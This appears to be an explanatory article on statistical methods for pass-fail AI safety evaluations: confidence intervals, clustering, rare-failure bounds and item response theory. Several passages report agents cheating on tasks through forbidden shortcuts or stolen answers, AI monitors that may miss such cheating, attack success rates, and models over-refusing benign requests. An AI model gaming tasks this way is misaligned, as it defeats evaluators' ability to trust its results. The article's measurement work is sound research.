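# Statistical models for pass-fail results in AI safety evaluations

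## What does a pass-fail safety evaluation record?

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when it has the chance to do something harmful or dishonest, for example when a user asks for help with a weapon or when the model could cheat on a task. Many evaluations reduce each response to pass or fail. Developers, government institutes and independent testers then publish one percentage for each model, and readers rank the models by it. Evaluators do not yet share a standard statistical method for deciding whether a gap between two percentages reflects a real difference in safety. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft guide in January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

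Evaluators can analyse pass-fail results with a plain average, a mixed-effects logistic regression, or item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. All three start from the same table of ones and zeros.

### The table of results

A pass-fail safety evaluation records graded responses, one per table entry. An *item* is one test case, usually a prompt or a task. A *run* is one response of a model to an item. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same item with different random seeds can end differently. A *grader*, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model, labels each run. A *pass* is a response that the grader labels safe. It is recorded as 1, and a fail is recorded as 0. Each entry is identified by its model, item, run and grader. For example, an entry might show that the first grader passed Model A's third run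 on prompt 17. The *pass rate*, also called mean accuracy, is the share of entries that are 1.

Most real tables contain less information than this. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks (fixed, reusable sets of items) with 5,255 items in total. It used a single run per model and item, with the models' randomness set to its minimum, and the one grader that each benchmark's makers prescribe. The result is in effect a grid of models by items, and it is incomplete. Only 169 of the models have complete responses on all eight benchmarks, and only 134 have a valid grade for every item that the analysis kept. With one run per cell, it is also impossible to tell, when a model fails an item, whether it always fails that item or only sometimes.

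*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models once on every combination of 23 hacking tasks and three versions of the instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs with no gaps. In late 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used old logs it had collected for other purposes. The number of runs differed between models on one set of 40 hacking tasks, while each model had one run per task on a set of 498 coding tasks. When the number of runs is uneven, an average over all runs gives the most weight to the items with the most runs.

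### What earns a 1

The most familiar kind of safety evaluation measures refusal of harmful requests, so a pass is usually a refusal. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, a developer's test report from August 2025, gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for its predecessor. Some testers instead publish an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts or target behaviours that they count as producing an unsafe response, so lower is better. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of its own tests, lists the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse as 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

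Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which the model refuses a benign request because it looks harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives *How do I kill a Python process?*, a question about stopping a computer program, as an example of a safe prompt. An over-refusal test scores an answer as 1 and a refusal as 0. The paper's audit found that the small open model Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of the safe prompts on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44%. A model that refused everything would score 100% on a harmful-request test and 0% on an over-refusal test, so either figure alone is easy to game. Anthropic published both figures for Claude Opus 4.1 and still reported both in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5.

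Tests for cheating by agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps, produce the same kind of table from much longer runs. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. An AI monitor reads all of the agent's reasoning and actions in a run and labels the run. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Gray Swan runs a similar test and scores each model by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

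A "pass" can mean different things in capability and safety tests. In a capability test, a 1 means that the agent completed the task. If the agent did so by stealing the answer, the run is scored 1 in the capability table but 0 in the safety table. Kouremetis found that, under the ordinary instructions, models completed 41.5% of the tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating.

Reducing a response to one digit always discards information. If the grader's rule counts any help as a fail, half a recipe for a poison and the whole recipe both become a 0. The grader can also be wrong. Testers lose more information when they merge several tables into one overall safety score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that models with similar overall scores can have very different profiles.

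The cells in these tables come in *clusters*, groups of results that tend to agree. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's 25 scenarios lie in only 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework also from the UK institute, describes evaluation data in general as nested, with repeated runs inside items, items inside subdomains and subdomains inside domains. Five runs of one prompt resemble each other more than single runs of five unrelated prompts do, so a count of cells can greatly exaggerate how much an evaluator has learned.

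### Two invented models

In an invented example, an evaluator runs models A and B five times each on 100 harmful prompts, so each model has 500 graded responses. The prompts form 20 families of five, and the prompts in each family are rewordings of one request. One grader labels every response, and for now we assume that all its labels are correct.

| Families | Prompts | A, on each prompt | B, on each prompt | A's passes | B's passes |
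|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 80 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 400 | 400 |
| 17–18 | 10 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 30 | 50 |
| 19 | 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 100 | | | 445 of 500 (89%) | 465 of 500 (93%) |

The bottom row shows that B fails on 35 of 500 responses and A on 55, but this is weaker evidence that B is safer than the number of responses suggests. The two models have identical results on 16 of the 20 families, so the whole gap comes from four underlying requests, and A does better on one of them.

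### Chance, log-odds and error

A model's *probability of passing* an item is the share of runs it would pass if the evaluator ran that item indefinitely. Five runs give only a rough estimate of this probability. A model with a 90% chance of refusing a given prompt will refuse all five times in 59% of such tests, so the perfect scores in the first row of the table do not establish that either model is perfectly safe on those prompts. A score of 3 out of 5 is also ambiguous, because it would occur about 23% of the time if the true probability were 40% and about 20% of the time if it were 80%.

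Statisticians often convert probabilities to *log-odds*, which can take any value instead of being confined between 0% and 100%. This suits a regression that adds effects together. The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so they are 1 when the chance of passing is 50%, 9 when it is 90% and 99 when it is 99%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which gives 0, 2.20 and 4.60 for those three chances. Chances below 50% give negative log-odds, such as −2.20 for 10%.

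The change of scale also alters how large a gap looks. A's 89% and B's 93% correspond to log-odds of 2.09 and 2.59, a difference of 0.50. A rise from 50% to 54% is also four points, but the difference in log-odds is only 0.16. That seems right if failures matter most, because B fails 36% less often than A, whereas a model that improves from 50% to 54% reduces its failures by only 8%. Many published safety results are close to 0% or 100%, where the two scales differ most.

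If an evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times, the pass rate would vary a little. The *standard error* is the typical distance between such an estimate and the quantity it estimates. A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, calculated from the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) presents the usual formula for language models, in which the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. One of the paper's fictional models solves 83.6% of 164 programming problems with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, which gives an interval from about 77% to 90%.

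The "95%" describes the method used to build the interval. If evaluators used that method many times, about 95 in every 100 intervals should contain the true value, but nobody can tell from a single interval whether it does. The share that actually contain the true value is the method's *coverage*, which can fall below 95% if the method's assumptions are false.

Intervals in safety testing are often wide compared with the rates themselves. Faisal gives Gray Swan's cheating rate for Claude Opus 5.5 as 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the upper end is more than six times the lower. Anthropic's over-refusal rate for Claude Opus 4.1 was 0.08%, plus or minus 0.09 percentage points. The lower end of that range is −0.01%, which is impossible for a rate, because the simple plus-or-minus method is less reliable near 0% and 100%.

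Luettgau and colleagues describe a developer who must decide whether a model has cleared an 80% safety threshold. A score of 82% alone is not enough to decide, because the threshold may lie within the margin of error.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Repeating the whole evaluation can mean running the model again on the same 100 prompts, or writing 100 new prompts of the same sort and running the model on those. The average pass rate from the original test is a sensible estimate in both cases, but it estimates a different quantity in each, and its standard error depends on which quantity the evaluator wants to estimate.

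Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally separate the two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's expected pass rate on the exact items in the test. In this example, it is the average of the model's probabilities of passing, as defined above, across the 100 prompts. *Generalized accuracy* is the expected pass rate over the wider population of similar items, most of which nobody has written down.

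An estimate of benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because results vary from run to run, and this uncertainty shrinks toward zero as runs are added. An estimate of generalized accuracy has the same uncertainty, but it also depends on which items were chosen, and more runs on the same items cannot remove the uncertainty from that choice.

A failed all 25 runs of the request in family 20. A thousand more runs might confirm that A fails this request every time, but they would not show how common such requests are among all the harmful requests the evaluator could have chosen. If the test had included one more family like it in place of a family that A always passes, A's pass rate would have dropped from 89% to 84%. This five-point drop from changing one request is larger than the gap between A and B.

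NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of AI 800-3, shows the same pattern in real data, though the data come from GPQA-Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge rather than safety. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they account for the selection of questions. NIST notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which is directly relevant to A and B. Two evaluators could correctly draw different conclusions from the same table if one assessed benchmark accuracy and the other generalized accuracy.

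Benchmark accuracy is enough for a developer who reruns a fixed set of prompts after every update to check that nothing has got worse. Claims about how safe a model is in use concern requests outside the test, so they need generalized accuracy or something like it. However, Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a very large unseen population, and safety prompts are seldom chosen that way. People write them by hand, or keep them because an earlier model failed them, so it is unclear what population they represent. The wider interval accounts for random sampling error but not for bias in how the prompts were chosen.

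### Three ways to analyse the table

The average pass rate is the simplest analysis and the easiest to explain. The evaluator adds up the ones, divides by the number of responses and attaches a standard error. An advantage of this method is that it needs no theory of why some prompts are harder than others. However, the evaluator does need to work out which results are independent of each other. Treating A's 500 responses as 500 separate pieces of evidence will give a standard error that suits neither kind of accuracy. An average also hides differences between families. In the invented data, the averages of 89% and 93% don't show that A is ahead on family 19.

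A *mixed-effects logistic model* is a regression for the log-odds of passing. It gives each AI model an overall level and adds a deviation for each item, and if necessary for each family, to represent its difficulty. The regression treats these deviations, called *random effects*, as draws from a distribution and estimates its spread. Estimates for single items then move towards the average of all items, and they move furthest where there are few data, which is called *partial pooling*. Five passes out of five on one prompt would therefore give an estimated pass probability slightly below 1. Keller and colleagues recommend models from this class, generalized linear mixed models, for AI benchmarks. NIST reports that they can narrow the intervals but require more assumptions. Luettgau and colleagues build a Bayesian version, which combines the data with explicit prior assumptions, especially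 for evaluations with few results.

*Item response theory* extends the idea of difficulty by explaining each pass or fail through a trait of the AI model, the *latent safety score* θ, and properties of the item. An item's *difficulty* is the value of θ at which a model passes it half the time. Its *discrimination* is how sharply the chance of passing changes around that point. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat language models as test-takers, prompts as exam questions, and safe responses as correct answers. Because the items have their own estimated properties, evaluators can place two models on one scale even if the models answered different prompts. Estimating these properties requires many models, and A and B alone are far too few. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192 and still needed prior assumptions to keep their estimates stable.

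## How precise is an average pass rate when prompts are independent?

The average pass rate is easiest to analyse when the prompts are unrelated and the model answers each one once. The invented test meets neither condition, because its prompts come in families of five and each model answered every prompt five times. If the evaluator had instead written 100 unrelated prompts and run each model once on each, then at the same pass rates A would pass 89 and B would pass 93.

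### Where the standard error comes from

Let p be the probability that the model passes an item drawn at random from the population of interest. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the average result is p. A pass lies 1 − p away from this average, and a fail lies p away. The variance of a single result is the probability-weighted average of the squared distances, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). It is largest when p is 50% and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%.

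The variances of independent results add, so the number of passes in n items has variance np(1 − p). The pass rate is that number divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n² = p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root, √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula requires independent results, and related prompts call for the clustered standard error instead.

Because p is unknown, evaluators substitute the observed pass rate, p̂. The estimated standard error is then √(0.89 × 0.11/100), or 3.1 percentage points, for A and 2.6 points for B. The usual 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, which runs from 82.9% to 95.1% for A and from 88.0% to 98.0% for B. Because the items are a random draw, it is an interval for generalized accuracy.

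The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which the rest of the algebra doesn't need. Under the theorem, the average of many independent results with finite variance is approximately normally distributed (a bell curve), whatever the distribution of the individual results. A normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. However, the theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, and it gives no value of n at which the approximation becomes good enough. Most of the dispute about error bars for small AI evaluations is about what that value is.

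Rearranging the formula gives the number of items a test needs, which is 1.96² × p(1 − p) divided by the square of the margin the evaluator will accept. The developer in the earlier example, with a score of 82% and a threshold of 80%, would need a margin under two percentage points, which takes about 1,420 independent items. Halving that margin would take four times as many.

### Twenty passes out of twenty

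If a model passes all 20 items of a small test, p̂ is 1 and the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/20), which is zero. The usual 95% interval then runs from 100% to 100%, showing no uncertainty after only 20 prompts. A model with a true pass rate of 95% would get a perfect score in 36% of such tests, and the interval would miss the true rate in all of them. For that model, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

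In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) calculated intervals for several language models on a real 20-question test of tool use. Some of the usual intervals had no width, and others extended outside the range from 0% to 100%. Even with 100 items, the upper end of the usual interval exceeds 100% when a model gets 97, 98 or 99 right.

This happens because the pass rate and its standard error are calculated from the same data. If a sample happens to contain too few failures, the pass rate is too high and the standard error is too small, so the interval narrows when it should extend lower.

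### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, still uses the normal curve but does not estimate the standard error from p̂. To build it, take each candidate value of p, work out the standard error which that value implies, and keep the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. After 20 passes out of 20, a candidate of 84% implies a standard error of 8.2 points, and 1.96 of those added to 84% just reaches 100%, so 84% stays in. A candidate of 83% gets only to 99.5% and drops out. Solving for the two borderline candidates gives a formula, with z = 1.96:

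centre = (p̂ + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))

The interval's centre is the pass rate after adding about four imaginary results to the data, half passes and half fails. This pulls the interval towards 50%, noticeably when n is 20 and hardly at all when n is 2,000. The extra term under the square root keeps the width above zero even when p̂ is 0 or 1. A simplified version, the Agresti-Coull interval, adds two passes and two fails and then applies the usual formula.

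The Clopper-Pearson interval replaces the normal curve with exact binomial probabilities, the chances of getting each possible number of passes. It contains every p that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a result as low or lower. After 20 passes out of 20, the lower end is the p for which p²⁰ = 0.025, which is 83.2%. With independent results, the coverage never falls below 95%, but it usually exceeds 95%, so the interval is wider than necessary. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001), the standard comparison of these methods, calls the interval "wastefully conservative".

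A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about p before the test. A flat prior treats every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After s passes and f fails, Bayes' rule combines the flat prior with the results to give a posterior distribution, Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), which peaks at the observed pass rate and narrows as results accumulate. The middle 95% of the posterior's probability gives a 95% interval. For 20 passes out of 20, the posterior is Beta(21, 1) and the interval runs from 83.9% to 99.9%. Given the prior, the evaluator can say that p has a 95% chance of lying in this range, which an ordinary confidence interval does not allow.

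That statement depends on the prior when there are few results. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0% and 100%. In the tables of Brown and colleagues, it raises the lower end of the interval for a perfect score on 20 items from 84% to 88%. They considered the Jeffreys limit too optimistic for all-pass and all-fail results and proposed the Clopper-Pearson limit for those cases instead.

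| 95% interval | 20 of 20 | A, 89 of 100 | B, 93 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (Wald) | 100% to 100% | 83% to 95% | 88% to 98% |
| Wilson | 84% to 100% | 81% to 94% | 86% to 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 83% to 100% | 81% to 94% | 86% to 97% |
| Beta, flat prior | 84% to 100% | 81% to 94% | 86% to 97% |

With 100 items, the alternative intervals agree to the nearest percentage point, and the usual interval is one or two points higher at both ends. It therefore makes the worst plausible pass rate look better than it is, which is the wrong direction for an error in a safety test.

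A published safety result shows the same bias. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of such prompts as 0.33% to 3.09%. The usual formula would give 0.03% to 2.4%, which understates the upper end by more than a fifth.

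### How often each interval contains the true rate

Simulations can measure coverage directly because the experimenter chooses the true pass rate. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and they repeated the whole experiment five times. At 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their stated coverage even at the small sizes.

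The usual interval's miss rate of 7.5% instead of 5% is an average over all true rates. Safety results often lie near 100%, where that interval does worst, so Bowyer and colleagues' description of the shortfall as "fairly catastrophic" may be less overstated than it seems. The design also slightly favors the Beta interval, because the simulated rates came from the same flat distribution that is used as the interval's prior. When the experimenters drew the rates from other distributions, the Beta interval generally still did no worse than the usual one.

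In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a larger comparison to choose the default methods for evalstats, a software package for small AI evaluations. The comparison used 12 fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within ten points of 0% or 100%, and 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of pass rate and test size.

The comparison included the bootstrap, a popular method that needs no formula for the standard error. It draws n results at random from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates their pass rate. After thousands of these draws, the interval is the range covering the middle 95% of the calculated rates.

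| Method | Coverage at 15 items | Average coverage, all sizes | Lowest coverage in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (Wald) | 69.1% | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.0% |
| Beta | 96.7% | 94.9% | 81.0% |

The bootstrap did about as badly as the usual interval, and its coverage was still only 91.4% at 100 items. It has the same weakness, because resampling can only repeat results that were observed. If all 20 observed results are passes, every resampled set also has 20 passes and the interval has zero width. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

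The bootstrap looked better on real data. Arawjo drew small samples from large existing benchmarks and treated each benchmark's full result as the true pass rate. The bootstrap's coverage was 85.5% at 15 items and 95.3% at 100. Those benchmarks mostly measure capabilities, and their pass rates are probably less extreme than the simulated ones. Pass rates on a test of harmful requests that a model nearly always refuses are closer to those in the simulation.

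The Beta interval's lowest coverage, 81%, also matters for safety tests, because flat priors do badly when failures are very rare. A model with a true pass rate of 98% will fail at least one item in 18% of ten-item tests. A single failure is enough to put the top of the Beta interval at 97.7%, just below the true rate. The Wilson interval for the same result extends to 98.2% and so includes it.

Other recent work on AI evaluation also rejects the usual interval for small samples but does not agree on a replacement. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wilson interval's coverage was mostly within 2.5 points of 95%, but fell to 89% in the worst case, with 11 results and a true rate of 95%. It favors Agresti-Coull, whose coverage never dropped below 92.5%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026)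 proposes Wilson intervals for computer-use agents, even with as few as three runs. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of tasks that agents passed without legitimately solving them, uses Wilson intervals because many of its observed rates are close to zero. For most purposes, which alternative is used matters much less than avoiding the usual interval when a test is small.

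### Is a large test enough?

Miller recommends the usual interval with large tests in mind. The central limit theorem applies to any score with finite variance, so the same method covers partial credit and pass-fail results. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average when there are many questions. Miller also suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions, a figure from a calculation about comparing two models.

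The two sides disagree much less about a test of a given size. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual interval works for benchmarks with thousands of independent items, and Miller's target of 1,000 questions would rule out the small tests on which that interval fails worst. Neither side sees a use for the bootstrap on a plain pass rate. They still disagree about which interval an evaluator should use by default. Bowyer and colleagues would use a Wilson or Beta interval at every size, because these are as easy to calculate, do no worse on large tests, and don't require the evaluator to decide whether n is large enough.

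This is the better default for safety tests, because even 1,000 items can be too few for the usual 95% interval when failures are rare. Brown and colleagues calculated the interval's exact coverage, meaning how often it contains the true rate, for a true rate of 0.5%, which could be the failure rate of a fairly safe model. Coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. It climbs back to 94.8% at 953 trials, then drops to 85.2% at 954.

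The first of these drops comes from tests with exactly one failure. With one failure in n trials, the estimated failure rate is 1/n and its standard error is almost exactly 1/n as well, so the upper end of the interval is about 2.96/n. This is slightly above the true rate of 0.5% with 591 trials and slightly below it with 592. About 15% of tests of this size have exactly one failure, and all of their intervals stop including the true rate at 592 trials.

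The expected number of failures is therefore a better guide than the number of items. Many textbooks allow the usual interval if the expected numbers of passes and fails are both at least 5, or in stricter versions at least 10. Brown and colleagues showed that coverage can still fall to 87.5% under the first rule and 92.6% under the second, however large the test. Rare failures also affect the Wilson interval. Its coverage drops to about 84% when the expected number of failures is close to 0.18, because a single observed failure then gives an interval that lies wholly above the true failure rate and so overstates it.

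### When a test finds no failures

Many safety tests of strong models produce no failures. The estimated failure rate is then zero, and a one-sided upper bound is needed to show how high the true rate could be.

If a model fails a proportion q of the time, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 trials, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

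The rule gives modest assurances when applied to existing tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model that fails none of them could still have a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. The largest of the eight test suites in the same review has 2,100 items, and a perfect score on it gives a bound of 0.14%. These bounds assume independent trials, so 300 rewordings of ten requests would support a much weaker claim than 300 independent requests.

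A claim of less than one failure in 1,000 needs more trials. With no failures allowed, solving 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives n = 2,995 for 95% confidence, and 99% confidence requires 4,603. With one failure, the evaluator needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the claim at 95% confidence, and with two failures about 6,300. The evaluator has to fix the number of trials and allowed failures in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good invalidates the 95% guarantee.

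Even 2,995 trials may not be enough, because a model can meet the standard and still fail the test. A model that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%. An evaluator who expects the true rate to be only slightly below the limit therefore needs a longer test that allows for some failures.

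The same trade-off applies when distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. If a model passes all 149 trials, the evaluator can rule out a 2% failure rate at the 95% level, but a model with a true rate of 1% would do this only 22% of the time. A better plan is to run about 970 trials and accept the model as below 2% if it fails no more than 12. A model with a true rate of 2% would meet this criterion just under 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% about 82% of the time. Comparing two models takes more trials than comparing one model with a fixed limit, because both rates are uncertain.

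Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. That depends on the ratio of the result's probabilities under two hypotheses, for instance failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. With 520 prompts, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it hardly distinguishes them. The evaluator would need 4,602 clean trials to favour the lower rate by a factor of ten, or 458 if the two rates were 1% and 0.5%. A medium-sized benchmark can therefore provide real evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones.

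Readers can make these calculations only if developers publish the counts. Kaur looked at nine public documents from frontier AI developers and found just one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. If a developer reports only "no harmful responses observed", the upper bound on the harm rate could be 14% (after 20 trials) or 0.1% (after 3,000).

Running more of the same trials soon becomes impractical for the rarest failures. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, the test needs almost 300,000 trials without a failure. Kaur suggests that skilled attackers could produce more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts would, if their methods usually succeed against unsafe models and rarely against safe ones. An attacker's whole campaign then counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

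*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates how often models fail after extra training, when failures are too rare to count directly. In its experiments, 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failures, so direct counting could not show whether the extra training had made failures rarer. The method partly reverses the effect of that training on the model's outputs until failures are common enough to count, then extrapolates to the failure rate of the unaltered model. This takes far fewer runs than waiting for a rare failure, but the estimate's accuracy depends on whether the assumed relationship between the altered and unaltered models is correct.

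## What changes when prompts are related or run several times?

The formulas for independent prompts don't fit the invented test, because the evaluator reworded 20 requests into 100 prompts and ran each prompt five times. Putting A's 445 passes out of 500 into √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The same formula gave 3.1 points for 100 unrelated prompts with one run each, so the extra runs seem to have more than halved the error. Most of that reduction isn't real, because results from the same request tend to agree. For example, an evaluator who had seen A's first five failures in family 20 could have guessed the other 20 results.

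### Run noise and item noise

A pass rate can vary by chance, either because the evaluator chose different items or because the model responded differently to the same items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. Plainer names are item noise and run noise.

The law of total variance separates the two. Suppose an evaluator draws an item at random and the model has probability x of passing it. Let s be the result of one run on that item, 1 or 0. Then

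Var(s) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]

where Var is a variance and E is an average over all items in the population. Var(x) is the item noise, which is large when the model finds some items much harder than others. A single run on an item with pass probability x has variance x(1 − x), and the average of this over items is the run noise.

For A, the total is 0.89 × 0.11, or 0.098. Only the 15 prompts with 3 passes out of 5 vary between runs. Their observed pass rate of 60% gives a run noise of 15 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.036. A variance calculated from five runs is too small on average, so the standard correction multiplies it by 5/4. This raises A's estimated run noise to 0.045 and leaves 0.053 for item noise.

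With K runs on each of n unrelated items, the variance of the pass rate is

(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K) / n

Extra runs shrink only the run noise, while extra items shrink both parts.

Only run noise contributes to the standard error for benchmark accuracy, so A's standard error is √(0.045/500), or 0.9 points. The pooled standard error of 1.4 points is too large for benchmark accuracy and far too small for generalized accuracy, as the clustered calculation shows.

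Some evaluators report only run noise. They repeat the whole evaluation a few times and publish the spread of the overall scores. Wang criticises this method in Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents, where it is used to build confidence intervals. Such intervals cover only benchmark accuracy. The method also measures run noise inefficiently, because it ignores the results on single items. In Wang's example, with 100 items, five runs and a 50% chance of success, the estimate from overall scores has about 500 times the variance of one that averages the variation within each item, so its typical error is about 22 times as large.

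### The clustered standard error

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for questions that come in related groups. Let n be the total number of responses, s̄ the overall pass rate, and sᵢ꜀ the result of response i in cluster c. The formula is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ꜀ ( Σᵢ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄) )² )

For each cluster, the evaluator subtracts the overall pass rate from each result, adds up the differences and squares the total. The evaluator then sums these squares over all clusters, takes the square root and divides by n. When the results in a cluster are unrelated, their positive and negative differences mostly cancel before the squaring, but when the results pass or fail together, the differences have the same sign and add up to a larger total.

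At a pass rate of 89%, A should pass an average of 22.25 of the 25 runs in a family. It passed 2.75 more than that in each of the 16 perfect families, 7.25 fewer in each of families 17 to 19, and 22.25 fewer in family 20. The squares of these 20 differences add up to about 774. Dividing the square root, 27.8, by the 500 runs gives a standard error of 5.6 points. The same calculation gives 2.5 points when each prompt is a cluster, and 1.4 points, the same as the pooled formula, when each response is its own cluster.

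### The design effect

Survey statisticians call the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance the *design effect*. Suppose that every cluster has m responses, that each response has variance σ², and that any two responses in the same cluster have correlation ρ, known as the intraclass correlation. The sum of one cluster's results has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², or mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Independent responses would give mσ². The design effect is therefore

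1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, so clustering doesn't change the standard error, and m when ρ is 1, so each cluster counts as one response. Clustering multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect. The *effective sample size* is the number of responses divided by the design effect, which is how many independent responses would give the same precision.

For A's five runs of each prompt, ρ is the item noise as a share of the total, 0.053/0.098 = 0.54, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.54 = 3.2. The five rewordings in each family also had identical scores, which multiplies the variance by a further factor of five.

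| A's results, clustered by | Clusters | Standard error | Usual 95% interval | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response (pooled) | 500 | 1.4 points | 86% to 92% | 1 | 500 |
| Prompt | 100 | 2.5 points | 84% to 94% | 3.2 | 158 |
| Family | 20 | 5.6 points | 78% to 100% | 15.8 | 32 |

The 500 responses are about as informative as 32 unrelated prompts with one run each.

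Real benchmarks show effects of similar size. Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, in which several questions share a passage, and on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in ten languages. The squared ratio of the two errors is the design effect, which gives a rough estimate of ρ when combined with the average cluster size.

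| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is about a third of RACE-H's (roughly 1,030 against 2,890). Both are capability tests, and safety tests may cluster more or less strongly. Rewordings of a single harmful request seem more likely to cluster like DROP's questions than like RACE-H's, because a model that recognises the request in one wording will often recognise it in another.

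### Which level to cluster at

The clustered formula requires clusters to be drawn independently, so the right level of clustering depends on how the evaluator built the test. In the invented example, the evaluator chose 20 requests and then reworded each one. Choosing a different request would have changed five prompts and 25 responses together, so the cluster is the family. Clustering by family also accounts for the repeated runs, because every run of a prompt belongs to the same family.

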